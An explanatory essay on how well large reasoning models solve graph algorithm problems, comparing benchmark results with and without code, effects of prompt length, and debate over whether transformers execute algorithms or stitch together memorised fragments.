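*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Its benchmark has nine tasks on graphs of 8 to 160 nodes, taken from real networks such as streets, flight routes and Wikipedia links. Each answer is a single number or node, so one missed neighbour can make it wrong.

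When the open model Qwen3-235B-Thinking attempted each problem several times, its most common answer was correct on 97% of problems with 31 to 50 nodes and 58% of those with 81 to 120. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45% on graphs of 81 to 120 nodes and 36% on graphs of 121 to 160.

The next table shows how often at least one of several attempts was right, with and without code. The distance task is to count the nodes within a given number of steps, which breadth-first search does directly.

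| Task and model | 81–120 nodes, no code | 81–120 nodes, code | 121–160 nodes, no code | 121–160 nodes, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.3% | 100% | 43.3% | 100% |
| Distance, GPT-5-mini | 60.0% | 100% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Spanning tree, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.6% | 98.7% | 0% | 92.0% |
| Spanning tree, GPT-5-mini | 3.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages without code are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each probably rests on only 30 graphs, but the contrast with code is large enough to hold up despite the small sample. These models evidently had a method for finding a minimum spanning tree but could not carry it out without code on a hundred nodes. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of errors fits this. They examined wrong answers by a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on tasks that call for search or greedy choices, and found that mistakes in carrying out an algorithm were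 more than six times as common as choosing an unsuitable one. The model also often recalled the graph incorrectly. Another language model assigned these error labels, and people checked only a sample.

Language models do worse on larger graphs partly because they have trouble reading the longer descriptions. Zhang and colleagues kept the graphs at 80 nodes and 200 edges but gave the nodes longer names, which lengthened the text without changing the computation required. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at finding the heaviest triangle fell from 100% at 4,000 tokens to 22% at 64,000. A message-passing network can't fail this way because it doesn't have to find the edges in a text.

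These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better. OpenAI's GraphWalks benchmark tests breadth-first search on graphs written out in long prompts, with size given in tokens rather than nodes. On prompts below 128,000 tokens, AI Stats lists 77.3% for o3 (April 2025), 78.3% for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 93% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). A prompt near that limit can hold thousands of edges, while the largest graphs in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark have about 400.

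Prompt length still affected scores in the first half of 2026. On prompts above 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview, 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is a later model than the one that scored 93% on shorter prompts. At one million tokens, jc-aiwiki reports 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 79.4% for Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June 2026; the Mythos 5 score is averaged over five runs at the highest effort setting. Scores at different lengths come from different sources and perhaps different settings, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

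For still newer models, the developers' announcements provide less evidence. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), has no graph benchmark but includes a test of finding particular items in a long text. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to one million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement should have made failures on large graphs much rarer if they came mainly from losing track of edges in the text, but better retrieval alone would not remove failures caused by mistakes in executing the algorithm.

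### Do transformers match fragments of earlier computations?

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that transformers do not learn algorithms at all. It studied multiplication, logic puzzles and a small dynamic program that picks numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. For example, from 3, 5, 4 the best choice is 3 and 4. The paper represented each calculation as a graph, with a node for every intermediate value and edges leading to it from the values it depends on, though none of the tasks takes a graph as input.

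"Faith and Fate" argues that a transformer recognises pieces of a multi-step calculation that appeared in its training data and strings them together, without having learned the general rule. After training on about 1.8 million multiplications and 142,000 instances of a dynamic programming problem, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new problems of the training sizes but failed on larger ones, even when the training data included every intermediate step.

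To test whether success was related to familiarity, the researchers counted how often the pieces of each test calculation had occurred in the training data. The pieces had occurred considerably more often for problems that the model got right. A network that executes an algorithm imperfectly could also produce this correlation, since it would make fewer errors on steps that were more common in training.

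In multiplications of a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps. Those answers can't have followed from the steps by correct arithmetic. The network that sorted lists without running insertion sort showed the same kind of mismatch.

Dziri and colleagues also argue that errors must accumulate. If each step fails with probability ε and the model never recovers, it completes n steps correctly with probability

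$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This falls towards zero as n grows. But the argument applies to anything that makes occasional errors, including a person who knows the algorithm, so it cannot show that a model is matching patterns. Under the same argument, a model can still reach any finite length if ε is small enough or if it corrects its mistakes. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested did check their own work at length, but in most cases fewer than 30% of the checks found a real error.

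Later experiments suggest that the claim is too general. Transformers trained by Ye and colleagues learned either the degree shortcut or a method that carried over to unfamiliar graphs, depending on the training graphs. The architecture itself therefore did not prevent them from learning an algorithm.

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, found a similar split between tasks. They trained small transformers on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7 to predict the next state from the current state and the goal. One of these, T5, a pretrained model with 60 million weights, solved 81% of block-stacking puzzles of sizes 8 to 10. Every model scored 0% on a river-crossing puzzle, even at the training sizes. A legal move in block stacking depends only on the tops of the stacks, while every move in river crossing has to satisfy a constraint on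 the whole state.

The results on GraphWalks count against the strong form of the claim. A model that completes a breadth-first search over a large graph is very unlikely to have been trained on the same search, or on any long stretch of it. Its training data certainly included single steps such as "b is a neighbour of a, so add b", but an algorithm also consists of a few such steps applied repeatedly. If matching fragments means matching single steps and combining them correctly at any length, it is hard to distinguish from executing the algorithm. Dziri and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could not combine the steps beyond the lengths it was trained on. High scores alone do not prove that newer models follow breadth-first search, because nobody has traced the procedure inside them as MINAR did for a network with a ten-connection circuit.

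### What is unseen for a model trained on the web

Researchers generated every training graph for the networks in the CLRS benchmark, so it is easy to tell which test graphs are out-of-distribution. Nobody outside the developer can do this for a commercial language model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The synthetic data could include any number of worked graph problems, of any size.

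There are $2^{190}$ possible graphs on 20 labelled nodes, so a randomly generated one has almost certainly never appeared before. CLRS-Text therefore draws new test instances for each evaluation. This rules out memorised answers, but the new graphs may still be typical of the training data. To claim size generalisation, one would also have to know the size of the largest graph the model was trained on.

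Explanations and implementations of graph algorithms such as breadth-first search are common on the web, and CLRS-Text expects that most leading models have trained on such code. It considers fully out-of-distribution tests hard to construct for these models, so it trains Gemma on chosen problem sizes and tests it on others. This controls only the last stage of training, because Gemma had already been trained on a large amount of text.

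Models can also be tested on less familiar problems. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) collects 239 problems from programming contests, many of which need a variation on a standard algorithm or a new one. But contest problems are also public, often with solutions, so a model may have seen them in training. A stronger test would use a graph procedure invented after the model's training data ends, describe it in the prompt, and measure how accuracy changes as the graphs grow. The model would have to follow the description, because it could not have practised that procedure in training.
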